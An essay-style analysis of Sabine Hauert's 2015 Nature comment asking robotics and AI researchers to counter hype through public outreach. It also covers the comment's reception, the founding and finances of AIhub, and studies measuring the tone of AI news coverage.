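# Sabine Hauert's 2015 Nature comment urging roboticists to shape public debate

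## What Hauert argued in Nature in May 2015

On 28 May 2015 *Nature* published *Robotics: Ethics of artificial intelligence*, a comment in which four researchers each set out a concern about intelligent machines and a way to deal with it. They were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; Sabine Hauert, a roboticist at the University of Bristol; Russ Altman, who works on computing in medicine at Stanford University; and Manuela Veloso, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Hauert wrote about how researchers talk about their work, while the other three wrote about the machines and their uses. In her part, "Shape the debate, don't shy from it", she urged robotics and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers to answer exaggerated stories about their field by speaking directly to the public and policymakers. She also wanted universities and funders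 to train researchers for this work, give them credit for it and jointly fund it.

The terms "hype" and "outreach" are central to Hauert's argument. She used "hype" to mean public claims that exaggerate a technology's abilities or dangers, including both promises of robot butlers by next year and predictions of robot armies. "Outreach" means researchers telling non-specialists about their work through talks, articles, video or social media.

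### Hauert's position and the year of warnings

Hauert had been a lecturer in robotics at Bristol since 2014. She studied swarms, large groups of simple machines that follow local rules and together do what none could do alone. According to Hauert Lab's page *Sabine Hauert*, she earned a doctorate in Lausanne on flying robots, then spent three years at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) working on nanoparticles that cooperate to treat cancer. As an exchange student at Carnegie Mellon in 2005, she had worked under Veloso, her later co-author, on robot dogs for a football competition.

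She was also president of Robohub, a non-profit website where roboticists write for the public, which she had helped found in 2012. She later told IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine (2017) that a robotics researcher soon notices a gap between what robots do in the laboratory and how the public sees them. Other roboticists had the same complaint. In December 2012 Carnegie Mellon University publicised RobotRadar, a site where experts would respond to press reports and add the caveats reporters had left out. Alan Winfield of the University of the West of England, one of its founders, called "robohype" a real problem.

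During 2014 the alarm in the headlines spread from lost jobs and killer drones to human extinction. In May the physicist Stephen Hawking published an article in The Independent with Russell and two other physicists, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that the creation of AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last, and that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the danger. In October Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told a symposium at MIT that AI could be the "biggest existential threat" to mankind, meaning a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He compared AI developers to the man in the horror story who is sure he can control the demon he has summoned. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, also reported Musk's call for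 international regulation. In December, answering a question about the new software that helped him to speak, Hawking said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race" (BBC, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*).

AI researchers responded as a group in January 2015. Early that month, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers of this kind, brought about 70 of them to a closed meeting in Puerto Rico. The institute released an open letter on 11 January, according to Galef (2015) in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is mild. It argues that AI could bring huge benefits and that researchers should therefore study how to make AI systems do what people want. Russell heads the list of prominent signatories, which also includes the president of the main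 scientific society for AI, the founders of DeepMind and the machine-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, as well as Hawking and Musk. Agence France-Presse, in *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), highlighted the signatories' concerns about weapons that kill indiscriminately, legal liability for self-driving cars and loss of control over AI systems.

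Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) attacked CNET and BBC News for presenting the letter as a plan to protect humanity from machines or to rein in research. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to the letter, told the magazine that the popular press always went for the extreme angle of AI taking over, "but it's not that big of a worry for us". The magazine then added an update because Musk had just pledged $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial and warned that civilisation might not recover if things went badly.

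Later that month Tom Dietterich and Eric Horvitz, the current and former presidents of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published a reply to the "luminaries". *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015) begins with route planning, speech recognition and hospital software that flags patients at high risk, before turning to the fear of superintelligent machines. Senior people in the field had therefore already begun to speak up when Hauert urged researchers to do so. She proposed making this a habit and spreading it well beyond the presidents of learned societies.

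### The other three contributions

In the Nature comment, Russell wrote about lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. He judged that armies could deploy them within years rather than decades. He told AI and robotics researchers to take a position, as physicists had done on nuclear weapons, because doing nothing amounted to a vote for building them.

Altman expected AI to speed up discovery in biology and improve medical care. He worried that the benefits might go only to patients who could pay or who belonged to favoured groups, and he thought governments and developers shared the duty to prevent that. He also worried that doctors might be unable to explain a system's recommendations, since the systems that perform best are often the hardest to interpret.

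Veloso described robots that move around her university's buildings, escort visitors and carry objects. The robots ask for help with tasks they cannot do. They have no arms, for example, so they wait at the lift until a passer-by presses the button. Veloso argued that people and robots could live side by side in this way if researchers worked out how a robot recognises its own limits and how people come to trust it.

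### From silence to policy

Hauert begins by saying that hyped headlines irritate her colleagues and that some have stopped talking to journalists or the public. She gave an example in the longer version of the text, published on Robohub on 1 October 2015. *The Economist* had run an article on her cancer research under the headline "Hunting as a pack". She wrote that the article was good "but the title was hype", and that a colleague had written to her at once, worried that readers would think of nanobots taking over the world.

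The headline is an odd example of hype because it makes no false claim about nanoparticles. It is a metaphor, and it suits a researcher who, according to her profile at The Conversation, takes some of her swarm strategies from nature. The colleague was troubled by an association readers might make. If such associations count as hype, so does much ordinary popular writing, and researchers cannot get rid of it by being accurate. A later headline, quoted in *Dehyping robotics* (Hauert, 2017), supports her case better. It said she wanted to inject patients with "a trillion killer nanobots", when the particles were meant to kill cancer.

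Hauert wrote in Nature that the public researchers have abandoned includes taxpayers, policymakers, investors and the people the technology could help. In her account, the debate that reaches these people is largely one-sided. It makes them fear for their jobs, see AI as an existential threat and ask whether the law should restrain hypothetical technology. Roboticists, she wrote, spend dinner parties explaining that they are not evil and that they work on care for the elderly, safer jobs and the exploration of space and the oceans. These conversations are the only evidence she offered at this point. The lack of a survey or a count of headlines is forgivable in a short comment, but it means that her claim about one-sided coverage rests on an impression from inside the profession.

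She then argued that misconceptions can drive policy and funding as well as opinion. She was blunter in the longer version on Robohub, where she wrote that policymakers are considering laws that will "stifle the development of hypothetical technology". She named no such law in either version, but misconceptions could plausibly affect policy, since elected politicians read newspapers and answer to people who read them.

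Hauert concluded that experts must speak to the public themselves. Social media let them do this without going through an editor, and they could use it to report new results, acknowledge limitations, provide context and demystify the technology. She had used it to collect designs for cancer-treating swarms from volunteers, and had found her first doctoral student through a blog. She also wanted the field to produce leading figures who could engage with Hawking and Musk and set the agenda at meetings such as the World Economic Forum in Davos.

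Hauert did not defend the assumption behind this last step, that people who hear directly from researchers will get a more accurate picture. A reader could accept everything she wrote about headlines and still prefer another solution, such as better-trained science reporters.

### Four hurdles and a shared budget

Most of Hauert's comment is practical. She saw four reasons why researchers did so little outreach. Many had never tweeted, blogged or made a video. They had no time and saw outreach as one more chore. An audience takes years to grow large enough to justify the effort. Grant and tenure committees also gave little or no credit for the work. By Robohub's own figures, its audience grew from 938 visitors in September 2012 to 21,238 a year later and 80,772 in September 2015. A lone blogger could hardly match that growth, since Robohub was a shared site with more than 300 contributors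 by then.

Researchers therefore needed training, support and incentives, and Hauert presented Robohub as a provider of all three. She was recommending a model she ran, and disclosed that she was Robohub's co-founder and president. Robohub's *ICRA 2015 social media workshop for roboticists* (2015) announced a training session that she taught with two colleagues in Seattle on 26 May, two days before *Nature* printed the comment. The session lasted 90 minutes over lunch at one of the field's largest conferences, where she was also in charge of media. Participants came ready to turn a conference paper into a tweet, and the organisers hoped each would promote a paper on at least one platform by the end of the week.

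Robohub supported researchers by doing most of the work for them. It brought a camera to conferences, where researchers who were already there to present could explain a project in under five minutes for YouTube. Professional communicators and journalists helped with articles, provided the researcher led the story and controlled the result. The website then shared individuals' blogs and tweets with its own, much larger following, which helped researchers whose own audiences were slow to grow.

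Hauert conceded that the incentives had to come from funders and institutes. She proposed that they value shares, views, comments and likes alongside citations, the usual academic measure of influence. She gave the example of the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks. His 1986 paper on the "subsumption architecture", a method of building robot behaviour from layers of simple reactions, had gathered nearly 10,000 citations in about 30 years. A video of Sawyer, a factory robot from his company Rethink Robotics, had more than 60,000 views in a month. She asked which had more impact on public discourse.

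The paper averages about 28 citations a month, so the video's count is about two thousand times higher. The two counts are hard to compare, because a citation means another researcher found some use for the work, while a view may mean only a few seconds of curiosity. Hauert asked only about public discourse, and views are at least relevant to that, though they are a weaker guide to whether anybody understood anything. The video also showed a company's new product, so a promotions committee that counted its views would be rewarding good advertising as well as good explanation.

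Governments, institutes and industry associations already paid for outreach, but each project had its own strategy and reached few people. Her final proposal in *Nature* was that AI and robotics organisations worldwide pool a small part of their budgets, say 0.1%, to join up these efforts. A body that spends $10 million a year would contribute $10,000. Robohub's version asks for contributions from "every funding agency in the world", which taken literally would include funders of medicine and history and raise far more money. The *Nature* wording is more sensible. She gave no budget from which the 0.1% could be derived, so in both versions it seems to be a way of saying that the cost would be trivial.

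### Balance and promotion

Hauert asked researchers to help drive "a balanced discussion". She also openly asked them to promote their field. She wrote that public engagement brings in money, citing JIBO, a home robot whose developer, Cynthia Breazeal of MIT, had raised more than $2.2 million from the public. The Seattle workshop offered "success stories in leveraging social media to promote your research". Near the end of her *Nature* comment, she observed that a coalition of companies was lobbying American regulators on behalf of commercial drones, while there were few concerted efforts to promote robotics and AI research in public.

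People who are raising money for a technology have a reason to dwell on its promise. Winfield had made this point in *A crisis of expectations* (2013), the text of a talk published on Hauert's own website, Robohub. He described three gaps between what robots can do and what people expect, one each for the public, the press and funders. He blamed journalists for part of this and his colleagues for much of the rest. Roboticists describe their machines in human terms, calling a robot "intelligent" as shorthand for one that behaves as if it were. He argued that roboticists who tell a journalist that a robot behaves in some limited sense as if it has feelings should not be too surprised when the journalist reports that it has feelings. He thought over-promising had become "almost de rigueur" in grant applications, and he feared that disappointed funders would one day stop funding the field, as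 British funders did to AI in the 1970s. Neither version of Hauert's text discusses researchers' own part in the hype, and she treated exaggeration as something that happens to them.

On the most favourable reading, balance is a property of the whole public conversation. If film studios, anxious celebrities and corporate lobbyists are all talking and roboticists are silent, the conversation becomes more balanced when roboticists join in, even if each of them is partial to robots. This reading best fits the passage about the drone lobby, where Hauert offered research promotion as a counterweight to the lobby. She also asked for candour within each message, since her list of things to talk about included limitations, and she was later candid herself. In a 2016 Robohub round-table, she complained that robotics had become a "sales gimmick" and said it was still very hard to make a robot useful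 outside the laboratory. She had recently tried to buy flying robots for swarm work and run into the same problems as in her student days.

That reading defends the aim better than it defends the incentives. A researcher whose promotion depends partly on views and likes will learn what gets them, and a frank account of what a robot cannot do seldom does. The researcher's control over the final article doesn't solve this problem. It protects the work from a reporter's distortion, but it also removes the one person in the process with a professional duty to doubt the researcher. Dietterich and Horvitz came closer to building balance into the plan when they returned to the subject that autumn, because their plan included concerns about AI no matter who was writing. Microsoft, Horvitz's employer, quoted their article as calling for a channel to tell the public about the "opportunities, concerns,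 remedies and reality of AI".

### Fear as a mistake, and Russell's alarm

Hauert listed fear of an existential threat, along with fear for jobs, among the effects of one-sided discussion, and urged experts to correct it. But some of the alarm came from experts themselves. A few paragraphs earlier in the same article, Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, raised an alarm about weapons. He had also signed the warning with Hawking a year before.

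Hauert described roboticists assuring fellow dinner-party guests that they meant well and were not designing a Terminator. That reassurance also misses Russell's worry. He, Hawking and their co-authors had not accused anyone of meaning ill. They wrote in The Independent that the long-term impact of AI "depends on whether it can be controlled at all", which good intentions do not settle.

Hauert and Russell can be read as agreeing. She asked experts to speak in public, and he was an expert doing so. She objected to laws against hypothetical technology, but by his account autonomous weapons were only years away, so she could have backed a treaty on them without contradicting herself. She wanted leading researchers to engage with Hawking and Musk, not for the two men to keep quiet. The common strategy she called for was, in the Robohub version, for "training, support, and incentives", and did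 not require researchers to agree on a message.

In January 2015 Robohub published *Robotics needs to get political*, in which Winfield argued that ethical principles for robots must lead to standards and then to legislation, and that robotics was "too important to leave to free-market capitalism". He wanted society to debate what robots should not do, and he did not assume that better information would settle the question. By 2017 Hauert had moved toward his view, writing that roboticists needed to hear from the public as well as inform it. She listed people's worries, including that AI might harm or replace them and that its benefits might not be shared by all. She called these "real issues" that people could address only if the discussion was grounded in reality.

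At the 2016 round-table, Hauert's examples of opportunism included raising money for institutions that hoped to prevent a "robopocalypse". Some fundraisers may have deserved that, but she criticized their motives without examining the danger. Her *Nature* comment has a similar gap. She wanted to stop misconceptions from driving policy, but she didn't explain how to tell a misconception from a worry that some experts share. Experts disagreed about the existential threat. Selman thought it was a job for "a few people", while Russell thought that far too few were working on it.

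## How the comment was received and what grew from it

Reporters who covered the Nature comment wrote about killer robots. Live Science published *Killer Robots Need Regulation, Expert Warns* on 27 May 2015, the day *Nature* put the comment online. A day later, Griffin (2015) reported much the same in The Independent, in *Robots will 'become lethal' and leave us 'absolutely defenceless', leading professor warns*. Both stories cover Russell's part, which described a flying robot with a one-gram explosive charge that could pierce a human skull. They leave out the other three authors, including Hauert, whose part discussed tenure committees.

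The Independent's story would have suited Hauert as an example. It carries a picture of the Terminator, with a caption that puts autonomous killing machines 20 to 30 years away. Russell expected them within years, so the danger looks both more like a film and more remote than he believed. But most of the text is Russell's own words, so readers heard almost directly from a leading researcher, as Hauert wanted, and his words are alarming even without the picture.

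Live Science also interviewed Yoshua Bengio, who had an article on deep learning in Nature. He said that most AI scientists in the United States would find it very difficult to take a stand on autonomous weapons, because the military funded "pretty much all AI research" there. That is surely an exaggeration, but Hauert's list of four obstacles leaves out the one he describes. A researcher could overcome all four and still keep quiet for fear of offending the laboratory's funders. Her plan to have funders pay for outreach would not reduce that fear and could make it worse.

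Specialist websites gave her part no more attention. On 6 June Tegmark (2015), in *AI Ethics in Nature*, told followers of the Future of Life Institute about "four interesting perspectives" but named only Russell's. Robohub's notice of *Robotics*, published on 28 May, was a single sentence that repeated *Nature*'s summary without mentioning that one of the four authors was Robohub's president.

Hauert's comment reached a wider readership in December 2015, when Sean Welsh, a doctoral candidate in robot ethics at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, opened an article for The Conversation with her account of dinner parties and her sentence about the one-sided discussion. He blamed Hollywood for the panic about AI and could think of only two recent films, *Robot and Frank* and *Her*, that had avoided it. He wrote that real machines were more likely to become "innocently dangerous idiot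 savants" than malevolent overlords, because nobody knew how to make a robot want anything.

Welsh cited Hauert as evidence of public fear but did not mention her remedy. He put his hopes in two non-profits that had launched the previous weekend: the Foundation for Responsible Robotics, led by the roboticist and campaigner Noel Sharkey, and OpenAI, whose backers included Elon Musk. They were odd choices for calming public fear, because Sharkey's foundation worried that robots might cause mass unemployment, one of the fears in the passage Welsh had just quoted, and Musk had done as much as anyone to spread the fear of extinction. Welsh's conclusion was close to Hauert's in urging scientists to take part in policy debates, but he went further by asking them to argue about what ought to be done as well as what was true.

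The World Economic Forum's *Should we be concerned about the safety of AI and robotics?* (2015) reprints Welsh's article, with an added chart of the robot market and a note that publication did not imply endorsement. Hauert had wanted roboticists to set the agenda at the Forum's meetings in Davos. Seven months later its website quoted her, which fell well short of that goal.

### Citations and neighbouring arguments

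The University of Bristol lists *Robotics* under the title of Hauert's part and reports 138 citations in Scopus, a database of academic literature. That count covers the whole comment by all four authors, since Bristol's entry gives the full page range and *Robotics* has one DOI, the permanent identifier that databases use to match citations to articles. A paper that cites Russell on weapons therefore adds to the same total as one that cites Hauert on blogging. Weapons may well account for a large share of the citations, given what the newspapers picked out. Hauert had complained that citations don't measure a researcher's effect on public discussion, and this count can't isolate her effect on other academics either.

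Nobody seems to have published a rebuttal of Hauert's part, and scholarly work that discusses it separately from the other three is hard to find. This is only weak evidence that scholars agree with her, because short comments in *Nature* often go unanswered and few academics would write a paper against talking to the public. Scholars have debated her main claims, though, and their conclusions have not always supported her.

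Hauert gets the most support from *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019), a study of how AI came to be presented as an existential threat between 2014 and 2018. Vassilis Galanos uses the term "expanding experts" for prestigious people who carry their authority into another field, and he considers the AI knowledge of those who issued the warnings questionable. He follows their statements from the press into government policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States, and finds that experts were largely absent from the debate. He recommends bringing AI experts into policymaking. Hauert had asserted in 2015 that misconceptions could drive policy but named no case, and Galanos looked for how they might do so. However, policy documents are not laws, and a government that takes up a warning in one may be responding sensibly. Galanos's account also fits Russell poorly,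 since he had signed one of the first of these warnings and his knowledge of AI is beyond question.

Torresen (2018), in a review of the ethics of robotics and AI, viewed the warnings more favorably. He credits them with making the public aware that AI might change society and that designers should take this into account. He also thinks that questions from leading academics and business people probably have more effect than anything novelists and film directors imagine. If so, Hollywood is less to blame than Welsh supposed. Galanos and Torresen agree that the famous people who gave the warnings had influence, but disagree about whether it did any good. Hauert's argument depends on that influence having done harm.

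The philosopher Deborah Johnson and the computer scientist Mario Verdicchio share Hauert's irritation with alarmists but draw a different lesson. Their paper *AI Anxiety* traces the fear of runaway machines to three mistakes. The first, which they call "sociotechnical blindness", is to picture AI as a program that acts by itself. A trading program, for instance, does nothing until people put it into a stock exchange and treat its output as a bid. The second is to confuse the autonomy of a computer, which may only mean that its programmer can't predict the output, with the freedom of a person who chooses. The third is to jump to a frightening end point while skipping the many human decisions it would take to get there. The paper does not cite the Nature comment.

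All three points correct imprecise language, but they hardly reduce the danger. People can still build a system, decision by decision, and then find that they can't control it. Johnson and Verdicchio acknowledge that "inadequately bounded" AI can escape human control, and that switching it off will be more disruptive as people come to depend on it. They conclude that the public should direct its anxiety at those who invest in AI, build it and decide when it has had enough testing. Whereas Hauert wanted the public to listen to researchers, Johnson and Verdicchio want the public to monitor them, because the people who develop AI have interests that others may not share.

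Savannah Thais of Columbia University goes further in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024), treating researchers as key players in producing and spreading AI hype. She says that overestimating a technology exposes the public to dangerous products, narrows research to a few fashionable directions, and leads governments to adopt bad policy. Hauert also worried about policy, but she saw researchers as the people who correct hype, whereas Thais wants them to change their own behaviour first.

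Other roboticists carried on with outreach. *Robots in the Danger Zone* (2020) describes an exhibit for a Royal Society event where visitors had only a few minutes each. Children and adults controlled a robot to try to complete a challenge, and could talk to the researchers beside them. The paper's reasoning is close to Hauert's: coverage of robots replacing people has soured public opinion, so researchers should meet the public. However, its stated goal is to build "positive public perception", and an accurate perception may not be positive.

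### The "dehyping" talks

Hauert continued to make her case in talks, now using the word "dehype". Robohub posted a video of her TEDx talk in Berlin, *Dehyping robotics*, in December 2016. On 17 February 2017 she had a 15-minute slot at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Boston. The abstract of that talk (Hauert 2017, in *Beyond the Hype*) repeats the *Nature* argument in almost the same words. She promised to compare headlines with the facts and to offer "simple tools" for bringing them closer together.

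By July 2017 Hauert had better evidence, because she had joined the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, which surveyed the British public. In her magazine article that month, she reported that only 9% of people knew the term "machine learning". Among those who had heard of one of its applications, 75% had heard about it from mainstream media and 21% from entertainment. These figures support her case by showing that the press matters a great deal to what people know. They also count against the idea that most of this knowledge comes from Hollywood. They do not show whether the coverage was one-sided or frightening.

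She used the same survey at a seminar held by the Social Market Foundation (SMF), a British think tank, where she told her audience to think of robots as helpers that each do one task, not as replacements for people. According to the summary on SMF's website, "three in four people relied on the mainstream media" for news of the field. In Hauert's version, three-quarters of a smaller group had come across an application there. The summary was friendly to her argument against exaggeration, but it slightly exaggerated this finding, and no journalist was responsible.

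Her colleagues had similar complaints. Robohub's *Public perceptions of robotics and AI, what's your pet peeve?* (2016) contains a better example of hype than any in her *Nature* text. Samantha Payne of Open Bionics, a company that makes artificial arms, pointed out that newspapers kept reporting "mind-controlled" arms when all of them worked by sensing muscles. The error is optimistic and easy to check. Audrow Nash, who directed a robotics podcast, was annoyed by brilliant people who speak outside their field, as was Galanos. Frank Tobe, an editor, accused the media of presenting AI as threatening because it made better headlines, but he admitted that software able to write software was threatening, among other things.

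Robohub's *lessons from brexit and learning to better communicate robotics research and innovation* compares the fear of robots with the hostility to immigrants in Britain's referendum debate. In both cases, it argues, people imagine strangers with unknowable motives who are welcome at first, then take jobs and leave communities empty. On this view, people are afraid of losing control over their lives. A researcher who correctly explains that robots are still clumsy may do nothing to ease that fear.

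### AIhub

The lasting result was an organisation, AIhub, which began with a conversation at a conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in early 2016. Hauert and Dietterich (2020) recall in *Launching AIhub.org* that Tom Dietterich was leading the association at the time, and that Hauert had "just published an article in Science" on how researchers could join the public discussion of AI. *Science* is probably a slip for *Nature*, since the description fits the Nature comment and the profile that Robohub printed with her Berlin talk that year mentions *Nature* and not *Science*. The comment seems to have helped bring the two together, but it was not the only cause, because Dietterich had been writing for the public about AI's risks since January 2015.

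They needed four years to gather support. AIhub opened in January 2020, promising daily news, opinion and tutorials written by people in the field, "without filter or intermediary". Its first backers included AAAI, the organisers of the two main machine-learning conferences, and RoboCup, the robot football competition. It had ten trustees and one full-time editor, Lucy Smith, a physicist with ten years' experience of scientific editing. The organisation behind it, the Association for the Understanding of Artificial Intelligence, became a charity on 17 March 2021, according to its *Governance* entry at the Charity Commission.

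In 2020 AIhub published more than 230 posts by more than 100 contributors from 20 countries, according to its *leading organisations form new charity to advance public understanding of artificial intelligence* (2021). That is between four and five posts a week, so the promise of daily updates roughly held on working days. It still held in late 2026, when the site published at least one item every working day from 24 November to 4 December.

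In the 2021 announcement, Dietterich named a cause of sensationalism that Hauert had left out in 2015. He said that some of it came from science fiction and some from "research institutions and scientists" who wanted attention. This is hard to reconcile with the promise of no filter, because if scientists exaggerate, readers need somebody between them and the scientists. In practice, AIhub employs a managing editor who fills that role. The site's choice of subjects also had a hopeful slant in its first year. Its first themed series covered how AI could serve the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, starting with health, climate and education.

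### What 0.1% would have bought

Hauert proposed that robotics and AI organisations pool 0.1% of their budgets for outreach, and the charity's accounts give a rough idea of what that could fund. According to Welsh's article, OpenAI's backers had committed $1 billion in 2015. A 0.1% share of that is $1 million, or about £670,000 at the exchange rate of the time. The Charity Commission's *Financial history* page shows that the charity took in £54,010 in 2021, £68,330 in 2022, £89,870 in 2023 and £64,840 in 2024, an average of about £69,000 a year. At that rate, OpenAI's contribution alone would have paid for AIhub for nearly ten years.

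OpenAI, however, expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of the pledged money in its first few years. If it had spent 1% of the pledge in a year, its contribution would have been $10,000, enough to run AIhub for about five weeks. Hauert's idea therefore depended on many organisations paying every year, which did not happen. The charity's income for 2024 was about $83,000, roughly what eight bodies would have contributed if each spent $10 million a year. Worldwide spending on robotics and AI research was many times larger than their combined $80 million.

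The money also did not come from the funding agencies she had addressed. AIhub's listed supporters are learned societies, conferences and a competition, and the Charity Commission's figures show no income from government grants or contracts in any of the four years. The association's income exceeded its spending each year, but about £60,000 a year pays for little more than a small editorial office.

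The association now also runs Robohub, which lists two members of staff for both sites, Smith and an assistant editor, and seven trustees, including Hauert and Dietterich. Part of the 2015 plan therefore exists, though the joint budget is tiny and the worldwide strategy Hauert imagined has become two websites. Researchers who want to write for outsiders can get an editor and an existing readership through sites that organisations fund jointly. The association cannot supply the incentive Hauert thought essential, because promotion committees decide what counts towards promotion.

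The readership has narrowed too. The Charity Commission's *What, who, how, where* entry lists "The General Public/mankind" as those the charity helps, but AIhub aims its content at "curious technology enthusiasts and the AI community". Robohub uses the same phrase with roboticists in place of AI researchers. Much of what AIhub published in late November and early December 2026 suits that audience, such as a list of forthcoming seminars, an interview with the winners of a conference prize, and a preview of work for the next big machine-learning meeting. AIhub also published an article on whether AI had changed mathematics for good, which would interest more people if they came across it.

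The people running both sites hope to reach everyone else "through mainstream media coverage of our articles". In 2015 Hauert recommended social media as a way to bypass editors, but eleven years later her organisation depends on editors to reach the public. This is probably sensible for an organisation with two employees, and a reporter who starts from a researcher's careful article may well write a better story. But the reporter still chooses which article to cover and what headline to give it, and in May 2015 reporters who had all four parts of the Nature comment chose to cover the part about killer robots.

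## Was the public hearing a one-sided story?

Two news stories about killer robots fit Hauert's complaint that the discussion was one-sided, but they cannot show what people usually read about robots and AI. Researchers have studied that with content analysis, in which people or software sort many articles by fixed rules. Most of these studies found more hope than fear in the coverage.

### The tone of the coverage

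The best evidence for 2015 comes from *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016). Horvitz had co-written the January 2015 reply to the "luminaries", so he shared Hauert's interest in how outsiders saw the field. Fast and Horvitz searched more than three million New York Times articles published from January 1986 to mid-2016 and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid online workers rated each paragraph on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic and marked any specific hopes or concerns it expressed.

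Over the 30 years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. But the share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of the technology had more than tripled since the 1980s. Worry about jobs had also risen sharply in recent years, while the hope that AI would make work easier had become less common. Hauert may have mistaken this real change in the news for its general tone.

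The overall ratio is more reliable than the trend in fears. Fast and Horvitz counted only 231 mentions of lost control in three decades, and they counted a mention even if only one worker marked it. When they checked that rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marks were wrong. They found a similar rise in talk of lost control on Reddit between 2010 and 2015, which makes the trend more believable. But they did not measure the balance of hope and fear in tabloids or on television, where a reader might expect more frightening coverage.

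They also rated paragraphs, whereas Hauert complained about headlines. A large study of headlines worldwide, summarised in *The guarded engagement loop*, found that most were neutral and that more of the rest were negative than positive. This is the best support for Hauert in the content analyses, because many people read only the headline. A headline can also stray far from its subject, as Popular Science complained about coverage of the January 2015 open letter. Even so, the headline study classed only about 24% of the framing in richer countries as negative.

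Researchers often believe that coverage is worse than it is. *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI* (Samuel, Diedericks and Derrick, 2020) reports interviews with 18 British and Canadian researchers who used AI to study health. Thirteen brought up exaggeration in public accounts of AI, some meaning inflated promises and others meaning stories about robots giving people orders. The team then read 90 newspaper articles on AI in health and rated 86.7% of them positive, meaning that they described benefits with little or no mention of harms. The sample is small, and people tend to be hopeful about medicine. Still, the interviewees were right about the exaggeration, and most of it was hopeful.

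Garvey and Maskal (2020) similarly found no support for the complaint that AI news in general is biased against the technology (*Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence...*). Rasmus Nielsen, former director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, has heard technologists complain in private about relentlessly negative coverage obsessed with "killer robots". In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, he responds with a review of 30 published studies, most of which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". He accepts that some reporting dwells on extinction.

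Coverage has become more cautious in some places since then. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, collected 8,924 articles about AI that 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East published between January 2022 and September 2024. They had two language models state the moral of each story and rate its tone. The morals of North American articles were more often about risk, greed and bias than those of articles from the other regions. But a North American article on AI had about a 33% chance of being negative, compared with 41% for articles that turned up in the same search but were about something else.

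Piper and Pearman also report that the regional gap in cautionary morals falls from 15 percentage points to 5 once they adjust for each article's tone. This adjustment is less informative than it looks because a model will usually rate an article that warns its readers as negative, so adjusting for tone removes some of the caution they wanted to explain. The comparison with other news is more persuasive, although it covers no British or European outlet.

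*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), which compares six countries, finds that news about AI's risks emphasises social, economic and environmental harm rather than extinction. In the United States, an outlet's politics influenced which risks it covered. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) describes the tone of three leading American dailies as cautious and finds that they wrote more about everyday uses and current effects than about speculative futures. Journalists thus produced coverage close to what Hauert asked for.

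### Who did the talking

The news was also one-sided because companies supplied so much of it. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018), in *An Industry-Led Debate*, examined eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. They concluded that reporters often amplified companies' self-interested claims and treated AI as a private commercial matter. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements or other initiatives, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). A third of the sources came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government. Elon Musk appeared in 12% of the articles.

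That study covered only eight months in one country and began after Hauert wrote. In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) used a wider sample of 1,588 articles from eight Swiss, German, British and American newspapers, published between November 2020 and November 2022. Trained coders recorded each interpretation of AI and who had offered it. Journalists themselves supplied 62.6% of the interpretations, business people 13.4%, scientists 11.5% and politicians 3.2%. The most common interpretation presented AI in terms of progress, usually favourably, and ethics was the least common of the six main types. Scientists had almost as much say as business people, and both groups tended to speak in favour of AI.

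In the same study, Zai and colleagues also analysed the articles with software, which found mostly unfavourable positions, although human coders had found mostly favourable ones. They attribute the difference to how poorly the software handled context. A reader who saw only the automated results could have concluded that Hauert was right about fearful coverage.

The evidence better supports Hauert's call for roboticists to shape public debate than her claim that the public was hearing a one-sided story. In a follow-up to the British study, the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* counted how often major news outlets mentioned the 150 most cited academic AI specialists in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. More than half of the specialists in each country had no mentions, and the ten most mentioned in each country received at least 70% of the total.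 How often other researchers cited them made no measurable difference, but industry affiliation did. The 16% of specialists who had one accounted for 64.8% of the mentions.

These figures support Hauert's view that most researchers were missing from the public conversation, but they do not show why. Some may have refused to talk, as she supposed, but the Reuters Institute attributes much of the pattern to reporters who are short of time and return to people they know will give a usable quotation. Companies also have large press offices, and they hire prominent academics, so an academic's fame may sometimes lead to a company job. A campaign to get more researchers into the news could just bring in more people with a product to promote. Coverage in the American dailies studied in *Disappointment or hype?* was more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. Robohub creates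 much the same situation with its rule that the researcher leads the story and controls the result.

### Optimism and exaggeration among scientists

Some scholars thought scientific publications were too hopeful as well. On 4 September 2015, three months after the Nature comment, *Science* printed *Acknowledging AI's dark side* (Didier, Duan and colleagues, 2015), a letter that criticised the journal's own section on AI as too optimistic. Its 15 signatories, from five countries, were mostly philosophers and specialists in science policy or the social study of technology. None gave a computer science department as an affiliation. People who study technology's harms may notice missing harms more readily than other readers, and the letter is their opinion rather than a count of the coverage. But the optimism they criticised was in a journal for scientists, not in the popular press.

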